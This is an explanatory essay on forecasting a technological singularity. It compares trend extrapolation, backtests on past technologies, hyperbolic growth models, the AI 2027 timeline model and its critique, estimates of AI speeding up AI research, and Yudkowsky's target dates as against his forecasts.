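The separate fits add up to the same number of systems in 2023 as the direct fit, but the direct fit has a ceiling nearly 40 per cent higher. In the separate fits, all three groups had passed their fastest growth before 2023, but in the direct fit, growth in the total was still speeding up when the data ended. The data therefore do not determine the ceiling well, even if AI does follow logistic waves.

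A count of famous systems also depends on who decides what is famous. The most recent systems have had less time to become well known, which would lower the end of the curve. The count also treats a chess program from the 1990s as equal to a model that writes software. The number of notable systems could level off, for instance because each costs more to build, while the best of them continued to improve quickly. In the fourteen months after December 2024, when growth should already have been slowing according to this fit, the longest time horizon rose about 18-fold. Jin and colleagues themselves expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends, as in the previous two, and their model cannot predict how large a fourth wave would be.

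### Testing extrapolation on past technologies

A close fit to the past is weak evidence for a forecast, whether or not the curve has a ceiling. A better test is to hide part of the record, extrapolate from the rest and compare the result with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran this test on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

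Nagy and colleagues compared six rules for forecasting costs. The best known were a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. One rule that combined the two laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. A ten-parameter model that fits past data well may also forecast badly.

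Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially, in which case both laws predict an exponential fall in cost. If production stopped growing exponentially, the fall in cost would slow under Wright's law but continue under Moore's. For AI, the equivalent question is whether progress comes with time or depends on rising investment. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

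Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know in advance how large the errors would be. They described the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + m + shock

Here m is the drift, or average change per year, and s is the volatility, or standard deviation of the random shocks. In a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent and the next forecast starts from the new level, whereas a forecaster using an ordinary trend line expects costs to return to the line. Shocks in a random walk therefore accumulate, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

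The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited record. With n years of data, the variance of the error t years ahead is

s²(t + t²/n)

The first term, t, comes from future shocks. The second, t²/n, comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from the error in the drift.

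Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on six years of costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the predicted range of errors closely matched the actual range. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to about 35 years of data, though only five technologies had records that long. In forecasts of more than 11 years, there were signs that technologies had improved more slowly than predicted.

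This is the best evidence that extrapolation can work, and it includes any changes of trend in those 53 records. But the sample is biased in the method's favor. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They could do this because they had the full records, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to exclude nuclear power. Technologies that never succeeded are also less likely to leave decades of price data.

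Later tests have mostly been shorter. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. The review also describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and extrapolations for the costs of six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower improvement than occurred. The long forecasts by Farmer and Lafond had the opposite bias, which suggests that there is no simple correction for optimism or pessimism.

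### From a trend to a range of dates

These tests ask what a technology will cost in a given year. A singularity forecast turns the question around and asks in which year a quantity will reach a given level. If the logarithm of the quantity follows a random walk with drift, the answer is a known probability distribution, the inverse Gaussian. For a threshold at a distance a, its mean and variance are

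mean = a/m

variance = as²/m³

Suppose the threshold is seven doublings away, the quantity doubles twice a year on average, and the volatility is one doubling. The mean time to reach the threshold is 7/2, or 3.5 years. The variance is 7 × 1/8, or 0.875, so the standard deviation is about 0.9 years. After 3.5 years, random shocks will have spread the quantity by about 1.9 doublings around its expected level, and growing by that much takes about 0.9 years at two doublings a year.

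In this example, the quantity has a 90 per cent chance of crossing the threshold between 2.2 and 5.2 years from now. The late end is further from the mean than the early end because a run of bad years leaves the quantity with more distance to cover and gives further shocks more time to accumulate.

A volatility of one doubling may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Their fitted line, if extended to a technology that doubles twice a year, gives a volatility of about 1.5 doublings, although no technology in their sample improved that fast. The table uses the error formula above to show approximately how the standard deviation of the crossing time depends on the volatility and the length of the record.

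| Record used to estimate the drift | Volatility 1 (years) | Volatility 1.5 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 years | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With a three-year record and a volatility of 1, the 90 per cent range widens to between about 2 and 7.5 years. Nearly all of the widening is at the late end, because a true drift of half the estimate doubles the crossing time, while one 50 per cent above the estimate shortens it by only a third. The average crossing time is now infinite because there is a small chance that the true drift is close to zero or negative, so it is better to report a median and a range.

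Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working year takes seven doublings, and two doublings a year is close to the slowest of METR's three rates. Counting from April 2026, the forecast range is mid-2028 to mid-2031 if the drift is known, and spring 2028 to autumn 2033 if it is estimated from only three years of data. More models per year would not narrow the wider range much, because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on where the record starts and ends. Forecasters mainly need a longer record, but the quantity may cross the threshold before they have one.

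### Breaks in the trend

All of this assumes the same process continues. Suppose the drift in the example changes after one year, when the quantity has completed two of its seven doublings. If AI begins to speed up research and the drift doubles, all seven doublings take 2.25 years. If investment collapses and the drift halves, they take 6 years, which is outside the range for a known drift. Backtests on past technologies show how often ordinary changes in trend have made forecasts wrong, but machines had not taken over the research on any technology in the sample.

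A backward extrapolation shows what can happen when a forecaster rules out a break in the trend. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the amount of functional, non-repeated DNA in major groups of organisms against the time when each group appeared. The points lay close to an exponential with a doubling time of 376 million years. Extending the curve back to a single pair of DNA letters dated the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion years. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and later reached the Earth.

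A simpler explanation is that the rate was different before the first cells, and several biologists have suggested that early evolution was much faster. Sharov and Gordon rejected this, arguing that the earliest organisms lacked the molecular machinery for rapid change. They may be right, but that is a claim about how evolution works, and the straight line on the chart is not evidence for it. Bacteria already have hundreds of thousands of letters of functional DNA, so the line has to run through almost 20 doublings for which there are no data. The stated error of 2.5 billion years allows for uncertainty in the fit but not for a different process before the record begins.

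The distribution of crossing times also describes only when the measured quantity reaches a threshold. The technologies in the backtests had prices, which people can observe directly, but a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Even a perfectly measured horizon of one working year would be at most a step toward a singularity.

A forecaster can add uncertainty about the threshold to the calculation. If the required level might be two doublings higher or lower, that adds a standard deviation of about one year, and the 1.4 years in the table for a three-year record becomes about 1.7. But no record of past doublings shows whether two is the right number, or how long the delay would be between an AI system that can do a year's programming and a world that changes too fast for people to follow. Forecasters have to guess both numbers or take them from a theory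 of how AI would affect research and the economy.

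## Dates from models of self-reinforcing growth

A forecaster with a theory of what produces growth can calculate a date from the theory instead of extending a curve. Ray Solomonoff did this for machine intelligence in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined a time when machines can do a computer scientist's work and asked how quickly a research community of people and machines would then grow.

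His model has two equations. In them c is the size of the community, with the human part counted as 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation makes the community grow as fast as people buy new machines for it, with R for yearly spending. The second makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose a so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

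dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending, this takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, and about $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point means R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. But the machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, and he thought finding one might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. His intervals for all the stages give a date between roughly 2022 and 2076. Nearly all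 of that spread comes from the uncertain time needed to find the theory, which the equations leave out.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before reaching it, though he still expected at least hundredfold growth in the last 11 years. The second equation is the weak one because it assumes that ten times as many researchers would make computing cheaper ten times as fast. Hanson later attacked much the same assumption in Yudkowsky's doubling series. Solomonoff's causal model also relies on extrapolating a trend, since it assumes that engineers will keep finding new chip technologies. He admitted that his only basis for this was "a faith based on performance of the past".

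### Ideas that feed more people

The economist Michael Kremer applied a similar loop to the whole of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everybody has some small chance of inventing something that everybody else can use, so the growth rate of technology should be proportional to population. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, and better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. If population P always rises to the level that technology can support, its growth rate is also proportional to P:

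dP/dt = bP²

This is almost exactly the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, but Kremer derived it from two claims that people can check separately.

He checked the claim about inventions by comparing regions. After the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another and from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans arrived thousands of years later. Eurasia and Africa did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the last people on Flinders Island had died out long before. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in the plants and animals available for farming. But a curve fitted to world totals could not be tested this way at all, because it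 makes no prediction about separate regions.

In Kremer's model, technology grows exponentially if population is fixed, and population stays constant if technology is fixed, so neither would become infinite in finite time on its own. Johansen and Sornette showed more generally in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that population, capital and technology can do so together even if none of them would alone.

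A causal model of this kind also identifies what would stop the growth, here the fall in family size that made population growth depart from its earlier curve. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this to explain why the world economy accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. The model does not predict when families will become smaller, so a forecaster using it in 1950 would still have needed a separate forecast of birth rates.

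### The exponent that fixes the date

Solomonoff's and Kremer's loops are both cases of one equation. If A is the level of technology and the research workforce grows with the technology it produces, then

dA/dt = cA^p

Growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1 and exponential if p is exactly 1. The growth rate, g = cA^(p − 1), changes at the speed dg/dt = (p − 1)g², which means that 1/g falls in a straight line when p is above 1. When 1/g reaches zero, A is infinite, and this happens after

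T = 1 / (g(p − 1))

Here g is the growth rate today. Suppose it is 0.5 a year, a rate at which technology doubles about every 17 months. The singularity is then 4 years away if p = 1.5, 20 years away if p = 1.1, and 200 years away if p = 1.01, and it never happens if p = 1. A forecaster who knows only that p lies between 1 and 1.2 can't rule out any date more than ten years away.

The exponent p combines several effects. Economists often write dA/dt = cR^λ A^φ, where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect later ones. When φ is below 1, constant research effort produces ever slower percentage growth. If effort rises with technology as A^s, then p = φ + λs.

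Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research. They estimate the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid when technology grows steadily. Multiplying this return by s gives the strength of the whole loop, L, and p exceeds 1 exactly when L does.

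This method can show whether an explosion is possible but not when it would happen, because the date depends on p, and p − 1 = (1 − φ)(L − 1). In the example above, if L is 1.5 and φ is 0, then p is 1.5 and the model reaches infinity in 4 years. If L is 1.5 and φ is 0.8, then p is 1.1 and it takes 20 years. Steady growth in the past could look the same in both cases.

### World output and the year 2047

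In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the exponent from gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considered output a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. In 1990 dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

He added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, each of which affects all later growth. He then simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 starting in 2019. In the first set, output reached infinity by 1527 in half of the histories. In the second, the median year was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never reaches infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

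Those figures allow for random shocks and errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to one date and predicting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the equation were right, high and low results would not cluster like this. Roodman called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but suggested that this meant little.

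The recent low observations make a large difference to the date. Roodman's smooth curve through his data passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies p of about 1.56. On that curve, output should have been growing by about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019. It had actually taken 19 years to double, which is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula for T gives 49 years and a date of 2068, just outside Roodman's range. His model still gives 2047 because growth in it depends on the size of the economy, so three decades of slower growth count as bad luck. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, such as smaller families, the singularity would be expected later or not at all.

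Roodman also used a toy economy to show how ordinary economic theory produces acceleration. Output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and people reinvest part of it in all four. Each input starts at 1, as does output. In the first generation each input doubles. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold to 36. One more round would multiply it by 49. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, unaffected by the economy. Roodman found that implausible, since richer societies spend more on research. But when he added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concluded that infinite output in the model is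 a sign of instability, and that actual output might soar, plunge or do both.

Roodman's updated version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), keeps the median of 2047 but presents it as an "outside view", an estimate from historical base rates. He contrasts this with the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population stops growing and poorer countries catch up. Base rates are most useful when there are many similar cases, but world history has only one economy and perhaps two great accelerations, from farming and industry.

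An essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, calculates that the 2020 model gives an even chance that annual growth will reach 30 per cent by 2043. It also suggests how to reconcile the two views. If new ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates only while extra output leads to a larger population, which it no longer does. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration. Whether the 2047 date holds would then depend on when AI can do research, and the 12,000 years of data on economic output contain no information about that.

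### An AI that improves itself

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, by the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), models the growth of AI without including population or output. While people design AI, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to human intelligence. When AI reaches the human level, it takes over the design work, and its growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, so p = 2.

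He measured AI by processor speed, which he assumed doubles every 18 months, and assumed the human brain was 100 times as fast as the fastest computer of the day. On these assumptions, AI matches the brain in 10 years and its speed becomes infinite 2.2 years later, in about 2032. The table shows how other assumptions change the date, using the same starting point and growth rate.

| Assumption changed | Date of infinity |
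|---|---|
| None | 2032 |
| The brain is ten times as powerful | 2037 |
| The brain is at the top of the range he cites (10²⁵ operations per second) | 2062 |
| p = 1.5 after the takeover | 2034 |
| p = 1.1 after the takeover | 2052 |
| p = 1 after the takeover | never |

Kendiukhov presented the calculation as an illustration. He acknowledged that how growth will depend on the designer's intelligence cannot be inferred from today's growth. This is the identification problem behind Yudkowsky's essay, and it remains even though the model specifies a cause of growth. He hoped for evidence from a gradual transition, in which AI speeds up its own design before it matches people.

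He also gives a case in which the growth rate never stops rising but A is finite at every date. In this case the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so dA/dt = kA ln A. The effective exponent is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. Even a reliable measurement of p above 1 would therefore not prove that a finite-time singularity lies ahead, since p may change as A grows.

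### Forty-five months for every remaining doubling

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, together with the models behind it. One model predicted when AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80 per cent success, would be long enough to make it a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job at 30 times the speed and a thirtieth of the cost. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth in the horizon and about the same to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

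They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which makes the next one 4.05 months, then 3.6, and so on. The sum of all the doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the present one. A computational physicist who writes as titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this sum depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The model would still give a date before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years.

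The two main forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about the required horizon. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, that disagreement affects the predicted date much less if growth accelerates than if it is steady.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Nikola Jurkovic) | 29 months | 45 months |
| 10 years (Eli Lifland) | 37 months | 73 months |

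The 45-month limit does depend on the 10 per cent. The limit would be 90 months at 5 per cent and 22.5 months at 20 per cent, and at zero there would be no limit. But the original model used exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating simulation, without allowing for uncertainty.

Data from the first year could hardly have tested the number, because the two rules give similar results after 12 months. The accelerating rule gives 7.7 times the starting horizon and the steady rule gives 6.3 times. In February 2026 the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was between four and five times the starting value. This growth is slower than both rules predict, but the measurements are too uncertain to choose between them.

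The forecasters had argued that longer tasks need progressively fewer new skills, so that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. This agrees with the 10 per cent rule, but titotal doubted it. An amateur might get through a week's programming with tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of such projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited the faster progress of 2024, which could equally be a one-off boost or a move to a faster steady rate. Finally, they argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. However, titotal showed that this counts against their case, because shrinking delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies.

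Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied within days, paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and agreed to drop the argument about release delays. They also promised to correct a misleading graph and to explain that even their "exponential" branch accelerates once AI starts helping with research. Lifland's updated model, which was already online, treated the 10 per cent as uncertain and gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

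They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still considered acceleration plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed to them much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecaster has to estimate important effects even where there are no data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* took a similar position, welcoming the critique but finding that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

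Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that leaving out acceleration is also an assumption, equivalent to setting the 10 per cent to zero. But the limit is the present doubling time divided by that percentage. The percentage was a judgement, so the resulting date was too, and running thousands of simulations around it could not make it better founded. The group's December 2025 model still depends heavily on a similar setting.

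### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Forecasters in 1985 or 2020 had no data on AI doing AI research. By 2026 there was some, and Cunningham and colleagues used it to roughly estimate how strong the feedback is. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

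The calculation follows one turn of the loop. Suppose researchers find algorithms that halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. With the same hardware, they can then train a model about 4.5 points higher on the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that research effort must double for every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant. To sustain that pace, the 4.5-point gain must therefore double the amount of research, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

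The actual figure appears to be lower. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. In February 2025, the gain had not been clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points that separate the leading Claude model of early 2025 from Claude Opus 4.8, and get 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, which is less than the doubling required.

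Cunningham and colleagues consider 9 per cent too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one part of research. But the figure is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. They think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

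The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates they list for leading models differ widely. The table changes only this assumption and keeps their others.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

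With the highest estimate, the 9 per cent return would already be enough. However, that estimate is from 2026, and research effort has probably also been growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. The data only weakly support the conclusion that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration.

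Crossing the threshold might also produce only a spurt. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before, and the acceleration would stop there. Shortages of chips for experiments or of good training data could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while most other work changes slowly. In that case AI research could accelerate without a technological singularity. Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and could help sustain the acceleration, but they expect this loop to be slower.

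Later evidence shows faster progress but doesn't settle what sustains it. METR's November study attributed most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI, but Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power, so the study can't show what would have happened without those additions. Large gains in employees' productivity also seem to produce much smaller gains in the rate of progress. If the 12-fold productivity gain that some employees reported was typical of the company, progress sped up by only about the fourth root of that gain. Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks are also evidence against a strong feedback loop.

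A visible speed-up would be a poor test of whether AI progress has become self-reinforcing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later generations of AI. It can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1, for instance because companies are spending more.

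The speed of the process also depends on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2013 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without delays, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Similarly, an AI system that can improve only by training a successor for months would develop much more slowly than one that can rewrite its own software in a day.

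Fermi was able to calculate beforehand that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium because he understood how neutrons and uranium behave. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood intelligence nearly as well. He hoped research could establish whether self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion or fizzle out, but he listed the date of an explosion among the things people would like to know and probably can't.

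## The difference between predicting a date and setting one

Long before he voiced those doubts, Yudkowsky wrote in the 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, "I do not 'project' when the Singularity will occur. I have a 'target date'." He wanted the singularity to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of causing it with AI if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where he worked, hoped to finish in about 2008.

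Yudkowsky had not inferred the 2005 date from data, so he could agree with a statistician that no data pointed to it and still keep it. In June 1999 he had told the Extropians that a futurist sees possibilities, while a "Singularitarian", someone who works to bring the singularity about, sees goals. But people can also be wrong to set a particular goal, and he chose these dates partly because of several forecasts.

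### A deadline set by another technology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to get from the world of 2000 to smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky called it an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future, not what course the future would take. When he announced the plan on New Year's Day in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he gave 2010 as the target date, assuming that work started soon. In the plan itself, he added that 2005 would be preferable and that the target was not the most likely date.

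He wanted volunteers to write a programming language and an AI toolkit that anyone could use and improve. Companies would adopt the tools because they made software cheaper to develop, and an AI industry would grow around them. With the industry's help, a small team would then build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself.

Yudkowsky based the target date on a rival technology, not on the total time these steps would take. He feared that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would lead to a war that might kill everyone, so he wanted AI to arrive first. To estimate how much time he had, he projected when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. His date was still 2020 for AI, and 2040 for copying human minds into computers. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002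 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012.

These figures show why he chose 2010 and would have liked 2005. The table's values are interpolated between the points he gave, with the remaining probability split evenly between early and late dates.

| AI finished in | Chance that nanotechnology comes first |
|---|---|
| 2005 | about 12% |
| 2010 | about 37% |
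| 2020 | about 97% |

He thought AI researchers would almost certainly lose the race against nanotechnology if they carried on without him, and that copying minds was too far off to be worth trying to speed up. He thought a project that finished in 2010 would probably win, though not by much, but recent breakthroughs were already persuading him that nanotechnology had at least an even chance of arriving by then.

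So the target depended on a forecast. Yudkowsky had made it by interpolating between experts' guesses, such as the 2015 date that *Wired* had attributed in 1995 to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. The forecast was badly wrong. Yudkowsky had given the molecular weapons he was trying to outrun a 95 per cent chance of arriving by 2020, but nobody had built them by late 2026. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but argued that nobody could count on having until 2020. A cautious planner may reasonably prepare for an early deadline that will probably not come, provided that hurrying does no serious harm.

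Yudkowsky called this kind of planning "navigation". A navigator scores each possible action by multiplying the probability of every future by its value and adding up the results, then picks the action with the highest score. In his example, one action gives a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, while another gives chances of 20 and 45 per cent. If a singularity is worth 1 and a war −1, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is better, even though it makes a singularity less likely, as long as the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. A navigator therefore needs the same probabilities as a forecaster for every action under consideration. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done the arithmetic, and thought it enough to get the quantities right to within a factor of ten.

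### Yudkowsky's other dates

Yudkowsky also made ordinary forecasts. He later recalled that his real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, which he had widened to 2005 to 2020 so that anything earlier or later seemed unlikely. In January 2001 he told a member of the Extropians list that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that he could rely on the singularity happening by then. He attached no plan or budget to that claim, and it was wrong.

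His third kind of statement expressed a hope and predicted nothing. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which nothing much happens until 5 July 2007, when the Singularity Institute asks to use the spare computing power that people worldwide donate on one day each month. The next day it announces that it is testing an AI, and carefully avoids the word "Singularity". These dates are more precise than any in his forecasts.

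| Date | What Yudkowsky meant by it |
|---|---|
| 2020 | When AI researchers would succeed without him |
| 2010, preferably 2005 | The target in his plan |
| 2005 | The target if he had $100 million a year |
| July 2007 | A hope, told as a story |
| 2008 to 2015 | His real guess |
| 2005 to 2020 | The same guess, widened |

Copying a single year from this table leaves out the information needed to judge it. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, to see whether people tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. He listed 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was Yudkowsky's target and the early end of his range, but never the year in which he thought the singularity would probably happen. Still, a fair list would have included the range, which, regardless of the target, had failed as a forecast by the end of 2020.

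Yudkowsky's targets and forecasts also influenced each other. In January 2001, he said he had moved his date to 2008 partly because he had cut his estimate of the computing power a human-level mind needs by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He thought the brain needs enormous numbers of cells because each fires only about 200 times a second, and that a faster machine could do the same work one step after another. He had previously expected computers to reach human equivalence, which he put at 10¹⁷ operations per second, in 2025. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the lower estimate makes that date 15 to 20 years earlier, between 2005 and 2010, a range that includes the institute's target of 2008. He had other reasons, above all his belief that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a network of ordinary computers, but extending Moore's law from his new estimate would have given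 about the same date.

He had also stopped asking how absurd it was to think that he would ever draw a pension, and started asking when he had to do the things he wanted to do before the singularity. The early end of a range is the wrong number to report as a prediction, but it is the right one for setting a deadline, just as a traveller who must not miss a train plans for the earliest time it might leave.

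### The shopping list and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the underlying distinction in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town buying the things on a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. He bought the wrong thing, and he can't fix that by changing the word on his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong, and he can correct it by changing the word.

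A forecast, like the detective's list, is wrong if the world turns out differently, and the forecaster should revise it as soon as the evidence changes. The AI Futures Project did this when it moved its dates after seeing METR's study of Anthropic. A target is like the shopping list. If the event doesn't happen by the date, the effort fell short, and changing the date to a later year doesn't fix that. Kelly, in effect, treated a target as a forecast.

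Anscombe's example does not cover targets that rest on false beliefs about what people can achieve and by when. If no shop in the town sells butter, the man's list is still not false, but whoever wrote it should have checked. We can judge a target by whether people made the effort they had promised, whether that effort could have met the date, and whether there was a good reason to want the event by then. Yudkowsky's target of 2010 did badly by the last test, because the threat that prompted it did not arrive.

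### What a plan predicts

Whether a date is achievable is a question about the future, so every serious target carries a forecast with it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sort predictions about AI into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000"
- scenarios, which describe what would follow if certain conditions held
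- plans, which are claims that anyone who carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal
- claims about the whole field, for example that human-level AI is impossible without some new kind of understanding

They treat a plan as a conditional prediction, which applies only if somebody decides to carry it out. Yudkowsky's more modest version was that if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and he spent it as he intended, there was a "reasonable chance", though not a certainty, of a singularity by 2005.

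The chance that the event will happen by the date can be much lower than the chance that the plan would work if it were funded and followed. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that someone provides the money, an 80 per cent chance that the team then sticks to the plan, and a 50 per cent chance that the plan then works in time. Multiplying the three gives 10 per cent. The planner can honestly quote the 50 per cent figure, but a forecaster who did so would overstate the chance of the event fivefold, unless other projects might succeed.

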